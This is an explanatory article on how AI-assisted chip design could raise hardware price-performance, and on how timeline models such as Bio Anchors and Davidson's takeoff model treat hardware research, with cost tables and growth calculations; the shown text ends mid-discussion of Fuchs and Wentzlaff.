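# AI-Automated Chip Design and Hardware Price-Performance in AI Timeline Models

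## How AI chips are designed, made and priced

Automated chip design is the use of software to do the engineering that turns an idea for a computer chip into a plan a factory can build. Engineers have relied on such software since the 1980s, and AI now does a growing part of the work. This matters to forecasters of AI progress because developers train and run AI systems on AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. AI could help design better accelerators, which would make AI cheaper to train and run, and some models of AI timelines include a version of this loop. OpenAI used its own models to help design an accelerator called Jalapeño, and it argues that such help can lower the cost of computing across the industry. The size of the effect depends on how much of a chip's cost and performance its designers control.

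Designing AI accelerators and making them are mostly separate businesses. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) manufactures nearly all of these designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's arithmetic circuits.

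### From specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages that together take several years. The work begins with a specification of the chip's purpose and its targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area is the amount of silicon the circuit occupies, and it largely determines what each chip costs to make. A year's delay can make a product fail in a fast-growing market.

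Architects then divide the chip into blocks. On an accelerator, they decide how wide to make the engines that multiply matrices, how much memory to put next to them, and how much data the connections between blocks must carry. They simulate many combinations before choosing one. AI already speeds up this search, because a program can score each candidate automatically.

Next, engineers describe what the circuit does in each clock cycle by writing RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in a language of the Verilog family. In most modern designs, only 20% to 30% of this code is new, and the rest comes from licensed blocks such as memory controllers. Engineers then verify the design, which means checking before manufacture that it does what its specification says. Verification can take up to 70% of a project's total effort. Engineers simulate the circuit on millions of randomly generated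 inputs. For selected blocks, they also use proof tools, which cover every possible input but cannot handle large arithmetic circuits. The team freezes the code when the tests have covered the agreed scenarios and no known serious bugs remain.

The steps after writing the RTL are more automated. Synthesis tools translate the RTL into a network of logic gates, which they pick from a library of ready-made cells for the chosen factory process. Placement software gives each of millions of cells a position on the chip, and routing software connects them through as many as 19 layers of metal wiring. Engineers repeat these steps, resizing gates and adjusting the layout until signals arrive on time and power use stays within its limit. After a last round of checks against the factory's design rules, which can exceed a thousand pages, they hand over the finished layout, a step called tape-out.

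Nearly all chip design relies on electronic design automation (EDA) tools from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The industry has been automating design for four decades and still cannot hire enough engineers. Wong and colleagues put annual growth at roughly 50% for chip complexity and about 20% for design productivity. If those rates are right, the effort needed to design a leading chip rises by about a quarter every year, so part of any productivity gain from AI will only offset that increase.

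### From tape-out to volume supply

Design ends at tape-out, and the stages after it are mostly manufacturing. The factory first makes masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. One set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. The wafers then go through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues estimate that wafer production takes three to four months, but they also give 8 to 12 weeks as the typical wait between tape-out and the first silicon. A customer who pays for priority can save several weeks. *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a February 2025 Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia, gives roughly six months from tape-out to a finished chip. The longer figure probably includes more of the packaging and testing.

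Packaging has become a demanding step in chip production. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so the largest accelerators combine several pieces of silicon, called dies. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS process, joins the logic dies (which do the arithmetic) and the HBM stacks into one module. The memory has to be close to the logic dies to deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

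Engineers then test the first chips on custom boards. The first version rarely goes into production. Any fix that changes the silicon needs new masks and adds months to the schedule. Better design work can therefore shorten manufacturing, because a bug caught in verification takes only engineers' time to fix and doesn't require another pass through the factory. Once a version qualifies, the factory raises output. The maker tests every chip, disables any faulty sections and sells the chip if the rest works. Nvidia almost never ships GPUs with all their processing units switched on.

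Google takes two to three years to go from hardware concept to deployment across its fleet, according to Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's systems and infrastructure, as Converge Digest reported from a 2026 industry event. Design can take much less time than that. OpenAI reports nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño. But even if design took no time, manufacturing would still take up to six months, followed by validation, any repeat tape-outs and the ramp to volume.

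### What a dollar of hardware buys

Analysts usually measure hardware progress by FLOP per dollar, also called price-performance, which is the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar of hardware buys. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. In practice, analysts divide a chip's speed in operations per second by its inflation-adjusted purchase price, as in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Multiplying the result by the number of seconds the chip will run gives the total operations per dollar.

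Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. For 8-bit arithmetic, that is 175 billion operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations over four years of continuous use at full speed. A chip's price is a poor guide to how much computation each dollar buys. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

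That calculation assumes the chip runs at full speed. Specification sheets give peak performance, the rate a chip reaches when every arithmetic unit is busy, but performance on an actual task also depends on memory, software and the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that takes memory and communication between chips into account. The choice of measure can change the trend considerably. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li found that capacity for agentic inference, meaning the running of trained models on long multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Increasing a chip's memory bandwidth may therefore make it far more useful without changing its FLOP per dollar as most analysts count it.

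The dollar side of the ratio is similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The production cost covers silicon, memory, packaging, losses from failed packages and module assembly, but not research and development. For Google and Amazon, which build accelerators mainly for their own data centres, Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. Comparing a Google TPU with an Nvidia GPU on these figures therefore means comparing something close to cost with a price that includes a large profit.

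### The price formula and four routes to cheaper computation

A chip's price has to cover the cost of making it, a share of the cost of designing it, and the seller's profit. If profit is a given share of the price, then the rest of the price equals the two costs, and so:

price = (production cost per chip + design cost / units sold) / (1 − profit share of price)

FLOP per dollar is performance divided by this price. Automated design could raise it in four ways: by lowering design costs, getting more performance from the same silicon, shortening the wait for new designs, and producing more specialised or competing chips.

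Design is the easiest cost to work out. If a design costs $500 million and the company sells one million chips, each chip carries $500 of design cost, about 1.5% of a price near $34,000. The $500 million is a round but realistic figure. Industry sources gave Reuters the same number for a single version of an ambitious chip, according to The Edge Malaysia, and said that software and peripherals could double it. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, points out that this assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse, which describes neither Nvidia nor Google. Synopsys quotes lower IBS figures for older processes, $542.2 million at 5 nanometres and $297.8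 million at 7.

If the $500 were removed, the fall in price would depend on how the seller set its profit. The table uses the B200's production cost and an 80% profit share. For comparison, the last two rows change performance and profit instead.

| Illustrative case | Price | FLOP per dollar, relative to the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $6,400 production, $500 design, 80% profit share | $34,500 | 1.00 |
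| No design cost, same profit in dollars | $34,000 | 1.01 |
| No design cost, same 80% profit share | $32,000 | 1.08 |
| 15% more performance from the same silicon | $34,500 | 1.15 |
| Profit share falls to 50% | $13,800 | 2.50 |

If chip design cost nothing and sellers kept the same profit in dollars, FLOP per dollar would rise by about as much as it does in two weeks at the recent growth rate of 49% a year. If sellers kept the same profit margin, the gain would equal about ten weeks of progress. The lower figure looks more realistic while AI companies want more chips than they can get, because sellers then have little reason to pass on the saving and might keep all of it.

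A much larger design bill would matter more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company spent $10 billion on research and development for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million units that Epoch AI assumes in its cost model, that is $2,000 to $2,200 a chip, or around 6% of the price. If Nvidia held its profit share constant, removing the whole sum would cut the price by about a quarter. This is an upper estimate, since the $10 billion paid for new technology as well as chip design. The saving would also happen only once, whereas timeline models depend on FLOP per dollar doubling repeatedly. Cheaper design labour therefore changes little by itself, and any large effect would have to come from the other three routes.

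Getting more performance from the same silicon raises FLOP per dollar in direct proportion, because the costs stay the same. The gain can come from a better architecture or a tighter layout. According to Wong and colleagues, Nvidia, AMD and Apple already work with TSMC on customised cell libraries that improve power, performance and area (PPA) by as much as 15% over the standard ones. Improvements of that size in every generation would add up, but whether AI can find them is mainly an empirical question.

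Faster development brings a chip to buyers sooner but doesn't improve the chip itself. Across generations, FLOP per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, so if every new design arrived six months earlier, buyers on any given date would get about 15% more FLOP per dollar. This is also a one-time gain. For growth to speed up, generations would have to come closer together and each still bring its usual gain. Part of that gain comes from denser transistors, which chip manufacturers develop on their own schedule.

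Cheaper design would also let more companies try to build specialised and competing chips, which sell in smaller volumes. Spread over 50,000 chips, a $500 million design adds $10,000 to the cost of each one, more than the B200 costs to produce. Few companies will build a chip for a narrow purpose at that cost. Vahdat thinks the two-to-three-year cycle also limits how far Google can specialise its hardware, and that a shorter one would allow accelerators for particular workloads, with large gains in cost and power efficiency.

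More designs could also mean more competition for Nvidia, and the last row of the table suggests how much room its profit leaves for price cuts. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. Part of that advantage exists because Epoch AI uses procurement cost for Google's chips, so an outside customer would probably get less of it. Lower profits would make each chip cheaper but wouldn't increase the number of chips made, as long as the competing designs need the same TSMC wafers and scarce memory.

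## Hardware progress in timeline models

A cheaper or earlier chip raises FLOP per dollar once, but forecasts of advanced AI depend on how fast FLOP per dollar keeps doubling over many years. Some forecasters extrapolate that rate from past prices. Others calculate it from the amount of hardware research, so in their forecasts AI can raise the rate by doing some of that research. Automated chip design can change only the second kind of forecast.

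### A fixed trend in Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, takes the first approach. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then worked out when a developer could afford that much. The date depends on how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient, developers raise their spending, and hardware gets cheaper. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, with growth tapering off as it approaches a maximum. Doubling every 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, or 256-fold over twenty years.

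Nothing else in the forecast affects this trend. If AI took over all chip design in 2030, FLOP per dollar in Bio Anchors would still double every 2.5 years. The trend already includes the usual pace of improvement in EDA tools, because past prices reflect four decades of design automation. A forecaster adding a further AI effect would have to argue that AI will improve chip design faster than earlier generations of tools did.

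### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced Cotra's fixed trend with a model of hardware research. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, rests on one product:

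effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on computation

"Software" here is the efficiency of the algorithms used in training. Because the three terms multiply, doubling FLOP per dollar has the same effect as doubling the budget. In Davidson's central case, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run of 10³⁶. At Cotra's rate, cheaper hardware alone would take 33 years to close that ten-thousand-fold gap. Better software and bigger budgets therefore close much of the gap in the model, even before AI speeds anything up.

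*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a simulation that runs in time steps and has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labour and effective compute. In every step, the research functions determine how much hardware and software improve. Those improvements and spending set the size of the next training run, which determines how many tasks AI can take over. When AI does hardware research, it makes computation cheaper, which allows larger training runs and more copies of the AI to do research.

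How strong this loop is depends on how much progress a given amount of research buys. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, the standard economic description of a field in which research gets harder as it succeeds. Let A stand for FLOP per dollar, R for the research done in a year and S for all the research done to date. Then

dA/dt = c × R × A^φ

where c is a constant and φ is less than 1. A year's research raises A by a smaller percentage the higher A already is, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating shows that A^(1 − φ) grows in proportion to S, so that

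A ∝ S^r, with r = 1 / (1 − φ)

The exponent r is the returns to hardware research. When cumulative research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles r times. FLOP per dollar therefore grows r times as fast as cumulative research, so r can be estimated from the ratio of their historical growth rates. Davidson's central value is 5.2, which means each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before.

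Two further assumptions slow hardware progress in the full model. Doubling research effort in a single year less than doubles that year's progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson also assumes that r falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits.

### Evidence on the returns to hardware research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on the returns to chip research. It measures the research behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell, which is the point economists usually cite the paper for. But density doubled more than twenty times over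 the same period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. That corresponds to an r (the number of density doublings per doubling of research) slightly above 5.

Davidson took the same economists' spending data, extended it, adjusted it for inflation and compared it with FLOP per dollar instead of transistor density. The table shows his results. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 28% a year means a doubling every 2.5 years.

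| Period | Yearly growth of FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Whole period, 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Returns to research were lower after 2008 than before. Davidson chose the GPU figure as his central estimate, and he describes the numbers in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The method also counts the entire gain as a result of research. If chips got cheaper partly because manufacturers learned from making more of them, the true return to research is lower.

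A bigger problem for applying this estimate to chip design is that Davidson's input is the research spending of the whole semiconductor industry, roughly $70 billion to $80 billion a year when he wrote. This includes TSMC's work on transistors as well as Nvidia's work on architecture, so an r of about 5 is the return to all of this work together. Nvidia's own research spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU price-performance by that 14% gives an r of 2, which is still too high for design because it credits Nvidia with its manufacturers' improvements.

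Davidson thinks research aimed at AI chips is the better measure over short periods, when designers can adapt existing process technology to AI, and that the broader measure matters more over long ones, when progress may need new kinds of computing. With the broader measure, his model implied that hardware progress would keep slowing through the 2020s, with FLOP per dollar doubling about every three years. The more recent trend is faster, at 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Davidson had warned that his forecast might be too low because spending on AI chip research was probably growing much faster than the industry total.

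### Spending, automation and delays

In the model, hardware research can grow because people spend more on it or because AI does more of it. Davidson expects spending to accelerate once governments and companies "wake up" to the value of AI, which he assumes will happen when AI could automate 6% of tasks. Research spending then grows by 17% a year instead of 4% or 5%. He based this guess on recent growth at Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and on American defence and space research after the Second World War.

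If cumulative research also grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double every nine months. Cumulative research would take a long time to reach that rate, because decades of past research make up most of the total. When annual spending switches from 5% to 17% growth, cumulative research takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. A sudden jump in the level of research would have a quicker effect, and Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it leaves out such a jump in human spending. AI could cause a jump by adding a large amount of research labour at once.

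To model automation, Davidson divides research into many tasks. AI takes over a task when a training run is large enough to produce an AI that can do it, and when there is enough computation to run copies in place of the people. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the effect with a simplified equation:

research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

K is physical equipment, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. The 0.3 reflects Davidson's estimate that equipment does 30% of hardware research tasks. In his data, which cover research in general rather than semiconductors specifically, labour accounts for 65% to 90% of research spending.

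If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, the equation implies that AI adds 17.5 percentage points to the growth of research input, about as much as rising human spending adds after the wake-up. Below a quarter, rising human spending adds more, and Davidson expects bottlenecks to raise this threshold. If chip design made up a quarter of the industry's cognitive research, automating all of it would only just reach the threshold.

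Early automation has modest effects. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of his work, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and development would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. In his simulations, hardware progress speeds up mostly in the last five years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks. The median doubling time of FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years with ten years to go, 2.7 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two years to go, and about four months in the final year.

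Davidson's full report caps research spending at 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year or 35 times the level at the time, while his summary gives a cap of 1%. Spending would not reach either cap soon, since even at the higher growth rate it would take about twenty years to reach 3%.

Manufacturing delays probably matter more. The model tracks the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production, so a better design helps only as new chips join the stock. Users can also add a lag between finishing a design and starting to manufacture it, but the model has no lag between developing an AI and putting it to work. Unless AI also shortens the two to three years that Google takes to deploy new hardware, many of the chips designed in the last two years of a simulated takeoff would arrive after the takeoff had ended.

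For this reason, the model's overall results provide little information about chip design. In Davidson's central comparison, help from earlier AI systems brings full automation forward by about six years, but this figure combines the effects of faster software progress, faster hardware progress and a larger economy. He also ranked the seven parameters that most affect takeoff speed. Returns to software research came fourth, and returns to hardware research were not among the seven.

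Later models differ in whether they include hardware research. GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025, also makes hardware efficiency depend on research spending. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, includes AI speeding up software research but takes the growth of computing capacity as given. Leaving hardware research out has little effect on the forecast if software research alone can drive rapid progress within a year or two, because new chips would come too late to matter. The omission matters more if a shortage of computing power holds back software progress until better hardware arrives.

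### Could better chips keep speeding up their own improvement?

Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, later took up the narrower question of whether progress would keep getting faster without any other help once AI does all the cognitive work of improving chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the probability at very roughly 65%. The estimate, which comes from what they call a rough research note, leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

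Their test is whether r is greater than 1. Suppose AI researchers double the total amount of research ever done on chips. The next doubling will take twice as much work. If FLOP per dollar has more than doubled in the meantime, the same budget now runs more than twice as many AI researchers, and they finish the next doubling sooner. If FLOP per dollar has less than doubled, the next doubling takes longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

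Davidson and colleagues start from the historical r of about 5 and adjust it. They assume that cognitive labour accounts for 60% of the input to hardware research, which lowers r to 3. They then double it to 6 because cheaper computation also lets a developer train a more capable AI, which does more useful research per unit of computation. They reduce it to about 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. Finally, they lower it by an unstated amount because some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits. They conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

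The doubling from 3 to 6 is the most generous step, and it rests on Davidson's earlier estimates of how capability grows with training. The conclusion doesn't depend on the doubling, because without it the same adjustments would leave r at about 2 before the final reduction. That reduction is more uncertain, since a past average can't show how quickly returns will fall near a limit. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chip technology has about six orders of magnitude of improvement left, which would allow acceleration to continue for some time.

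The 65% applies to "chip technology", which in these papers means all the cognitive research and design work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. Automating chip design would cover only part of this work. TSMC's engineers would still have to develop new transistors, and ASML's would still have to develop the machines that print them. Neither paper gives a probability for a loop driven by chip design alone.

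A rough calculation suggests that such a loop would be weaker. Suppose design has supplied half of the growth in FLOP per dollar, and research on design has grown as fast as hardware research in general. The returns to design research are then half of 5, or 2.5. The adjustments Davidson and colleagues made to get from 5 to 4 would lower this figure to 2, before any reduction for physical limits. Without the doubling for more capable AI, it would be 1, which is the threshold, and a smaller share for design would put it below that.

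Better chip designs can, however, enter production faster than better manufacturing equipment. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay, while a better lithography machine must first be built and installed in a fab. They estimate that production of a new design can begin within weeks and, based on the growth of Nvidia's AI revenue, that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Usable chips would take longer to appear than the first estimate suggests, because first silicon takes time to arrive and often needs corrections.

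Design may also be easier to automate than the rest of chip technology. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research. Experienced semiconductor engineers pass on much of the industry's knowledge without writing it down, the tasks are varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Physical experiments are less of an obstacle in design, where simulators and layout tools can score many ideas in software.

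### The limit from experiments and equipment

Critics of these feedback loops can object that research also requires physical work: engineers have to make test chips, measure materials and wait for time on expensive machines. If AI supplied a hundred times as much cognitive labour but the number of machines stayed the same, most of the new AI researchers would have to wait to use them.

The simplified equation in the *Takeoff speeds report* understates this problem. Because it multiplies its inputs, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of equipment. If equipment and labour had equal weights in such an equation, 100 times as much labour would produce 10 times as much research, and there would be no upper limit. The simulation itself uses a different formula, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which allows for bottlenecks. With equal weights and an exponent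 of −0.5, the value Davidson prefers for the bottleneck between automated and human tasks, it is

research output = (0.5 × L^(−0.5) + 0.5 × K^(−0.5))^(−2)

where L is cognitive labour and K is equipment, both set to 1 at the start. If L rises to 100 and K stays at 1, the first term in the brackets falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the second stays at 0.5. The sum is 0.55, and research output is 3.3 times its starting level. Even with unlimited labour the second term remains, so output can never exceed 4 times the starting level. At that stage more equipment is far more useful than more labour. With 100 times the labour, doubling the equipment raises research output from 3.3 to 6.1.

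The ceiling depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. It rises from 4 to 11 with a 30% weight on equipment, as in Davidson's model of hardware research. Davidson's own guess, which he calls wild, is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware progress about 100-fold. With a 30% weight, a ceiling that high requires an exponent of about −0.26, which would mean that clever researchers can replace experiments fairly easily, for example by simulating them.

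A bottleneck of this kind can stop the loop from sustaining itself. In the equal-weights example, a 1% increase in labour at first raises research output by 0.5%. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar then improves quickly enough for progress to accelerate. But once labour reaches about 18 times its starting level, a further 1% increase raises research output by less than 0.2%, and progress begins to slow unless equipment grows too.

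Still, even a capped increase in research could have a large effect for several years. Suppose annual research has long grown by 5% a year and then jumps to 3.3 times its previous level. With r at 5.2, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from 2.7 years to about ten months, then lengthens as the research accumulates. After 5.3 years, cumulative research has doubled and FLOP per dollar has risen about 37-fold, compared with 4-fold without the jump. So the objection is good evidence against endless acceleration, but it doesn't show that automated research would make little difference. The calculation assumes that the 3.3-fold increase applies to all hardware research, including work on new process technology.

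Equipment is probably a weaker constraint on chip design alone, because designers run most of their experiments on computers, and AI can use additional computers as soon as someone buys them. The constraint returns when a team has to fabricate a chip to learn whether a design works.

### One-off gains and faster growth

Reports of AI-designed chips usually give a percentage improvement or a number of months saved, while timeline models take growth rates as inputs. Three illustrative calculations, all using the recent trend of 49% a year, show how to convert such figures into growth rates. They use log growth, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, because log growth rates add when the gains multiply. For 49% a year, log growth is about 0.40.

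Suppose an AI tool produces a layout that needs 3% less silicon, and the whole saving shows up in FLOP per dollar. This one-time gain is worth about four weeks of the trend. The estimate is generous, since silicon is only part of a chip's production cost and sellers may keep the saving. If the tool saved another 3% in every new generation, with a generation every two years, and engineers would have found none of that saving themselves, growth would rise from 49% to about 51% a year.

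If AI cuts the time it takes to design a chip by 15 months, for instance from two years to the nine months that OpenAI reports for Jalapeño, and new techniques keep arriving at the same rate, buyers get each technique 15 months sooner. FLOP per dollar on any given date is then 1.65 times what it would otherwise have been. This gain is substantial, but it again happens only once. FLOP per dollar would grow faster only if shorter projects also helped engineers discover new techniques faster, perhaps because they learned sooner how their last design had performed.

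The third case changes the growth rate directly. Suppose design supplies half of the log growth in FLOP per dollar, and manufacturing and other factors supply the rest. If AI triples the speed of design progress, design's contribution rises from 0.20 to 0.60 a year. Adding the unchanged 0.20 from other sources gives total log growth of 0.80, so FLOP per dollar multiplies by about 2.2 each year.

How long this speedup lasts depends on how much better chip designs can get on a given process technology. If they can improve another tenfold, progress at the tripled speed reaches that limit in just under four years. By then FLOP per dollar is about 21 times its starting level, compared with less than 5 times on the old trend. After that, only the half of the growth that doesn't come from chip design continues, at 22% a year. Without AI, designers would take about eleven and a half years to reach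 the same limit, and by then FLOP per dollar would have risen 100-fold with or without AI. Getting most of those gains several years early could still matter a great deal for a forecast in which AI arrives within the decade.

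## Where past gains in FLOP per dollar came from

The last calculation in the previous section assumed that chip design supplies half of the growth in FLOP per dollar. We can test that assumption against past chips. Engineers have made computation cheaper with smaller transistors, bigger packages, better circuits and number formats that use fewer bits, and only some of these gains required better manufacturing.

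### The trend since 2023

The most detailed recent price series comes from Epoch AI, which combined sales estimates and prices for 24 accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides the sum by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

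When each chip is weighted by its share of the quarter's spending, a dollar bought 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A trend line through all twelve quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, so the rate depends somewhat on how one treats the uneven growth between them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

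Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
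| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |

Nearly all of the growth in FLOP per dollar came from buyers moving to new chips. Epoch AI lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but keeps a single price for every other chip, so its series misses any discounts on other older chips.

An older Epoch AI study covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar grew about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. GPUs that researchers used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but that estimate rests on 26 models and has a wide margin of error. The older study counted every model equally, regardless of sales, and measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which left out most of the gains from circuits built specially for AI. The increase from 33% to 49% therefore isn't good evidence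 that progress sped up.

### Shorter numbers and larger instructions

Epoch AI's newer series measures performance in bit-operations, which weight each operation by the length of its numbers in bits. The H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, and both come to 16,000 trillion bit-operations. A developer who switches a model from 16 bits to 8 gets twice as many operations from the same chip, but the chip's score stays the same. This makes it easier to compare chips that use different formats, but it leaves out much of the gain from moving to lower-precision formats, which was one of the largest past gains.

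Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated the size of that gain. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023) splits the rise in peak speed from the 2012 K20X to the H100 into four factors, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally 2024) extends the split to the B200. The shares below are shares of log growth.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
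| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger die area | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The products agree with the speeds Dally reports: 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X, 4,000 trillion for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200.

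Shorter formats help so much because a multiplier circuit's area shrinks faster than the width of the numbers it handles. On an older 45-nanometre process, Dally gives an area of 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one. The 16-bit circuit is almost five times smaller, so designers can fit more multipliers on the chip. Dally credits Nvidia's move from 32 bits to 4 with a 32-fold increase in speed. Epoch AI's measure cancels a factor of eight, equal to the cut in width, and still counts the remaining factor of four.

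The share of growth credited to number formats depends partly on definition. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving precision doubles a chip's throughput. By that rule, the eightfold cut in precision accounts for only an eightfold speedup, or 25% of the log growth instead of 41%, and the difference would count as better architecture.

"Complex instructions" are commands that make the chip do many calculations at once. In Dally's example, a processor spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting the numbers it needs. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, and the overhead falls to 22% of that energy. Energy per calculation drops about 17-fold. Nvidia introduced the circuits for these matrix instructions,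 called Tensor Cores, with the V100 in 2017. Peak speed rose from 21 trillion to 125 trillion operations per second in one generation, although the manufacturing process had barely changed.

Sparsity means skipping calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can double their speed if two of every four weights in a model are zero. Only developers who prune their models to fit this pattern get the gain. Epoch AI's figures match the speeds Nvidia quotes without sparsity.

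In Dally's accounting, smaller transistors and a second die supplied about a fifth of the growth up to the B200, and ideas about design and arithmetic supplied the rest. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* likewise attributes only a 2.5-fold gain to the move from 28 to 5 nanometres. These figures are peak speeds from a company that sells chip designs. Part of the gain also came from higher power use. Speed rose 5,000-fold while energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the B200 draws roughly four times as much power as the K20X. FLOP per dollar doesn't include the cost of that electricity, which the buyer pays separately.

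### How much depended on more transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about specialised chips. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to build a model of how much computation a chip should be capable of, given its process, size, clock speed and power limit. They then defined

chip specialisation return = measured gain / gain expected from physical improvements alone

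A return of 1 means a newer chip is better only because it has more and better transistors. A return of 2 means its designers also got twice as much out of the same physical resources.

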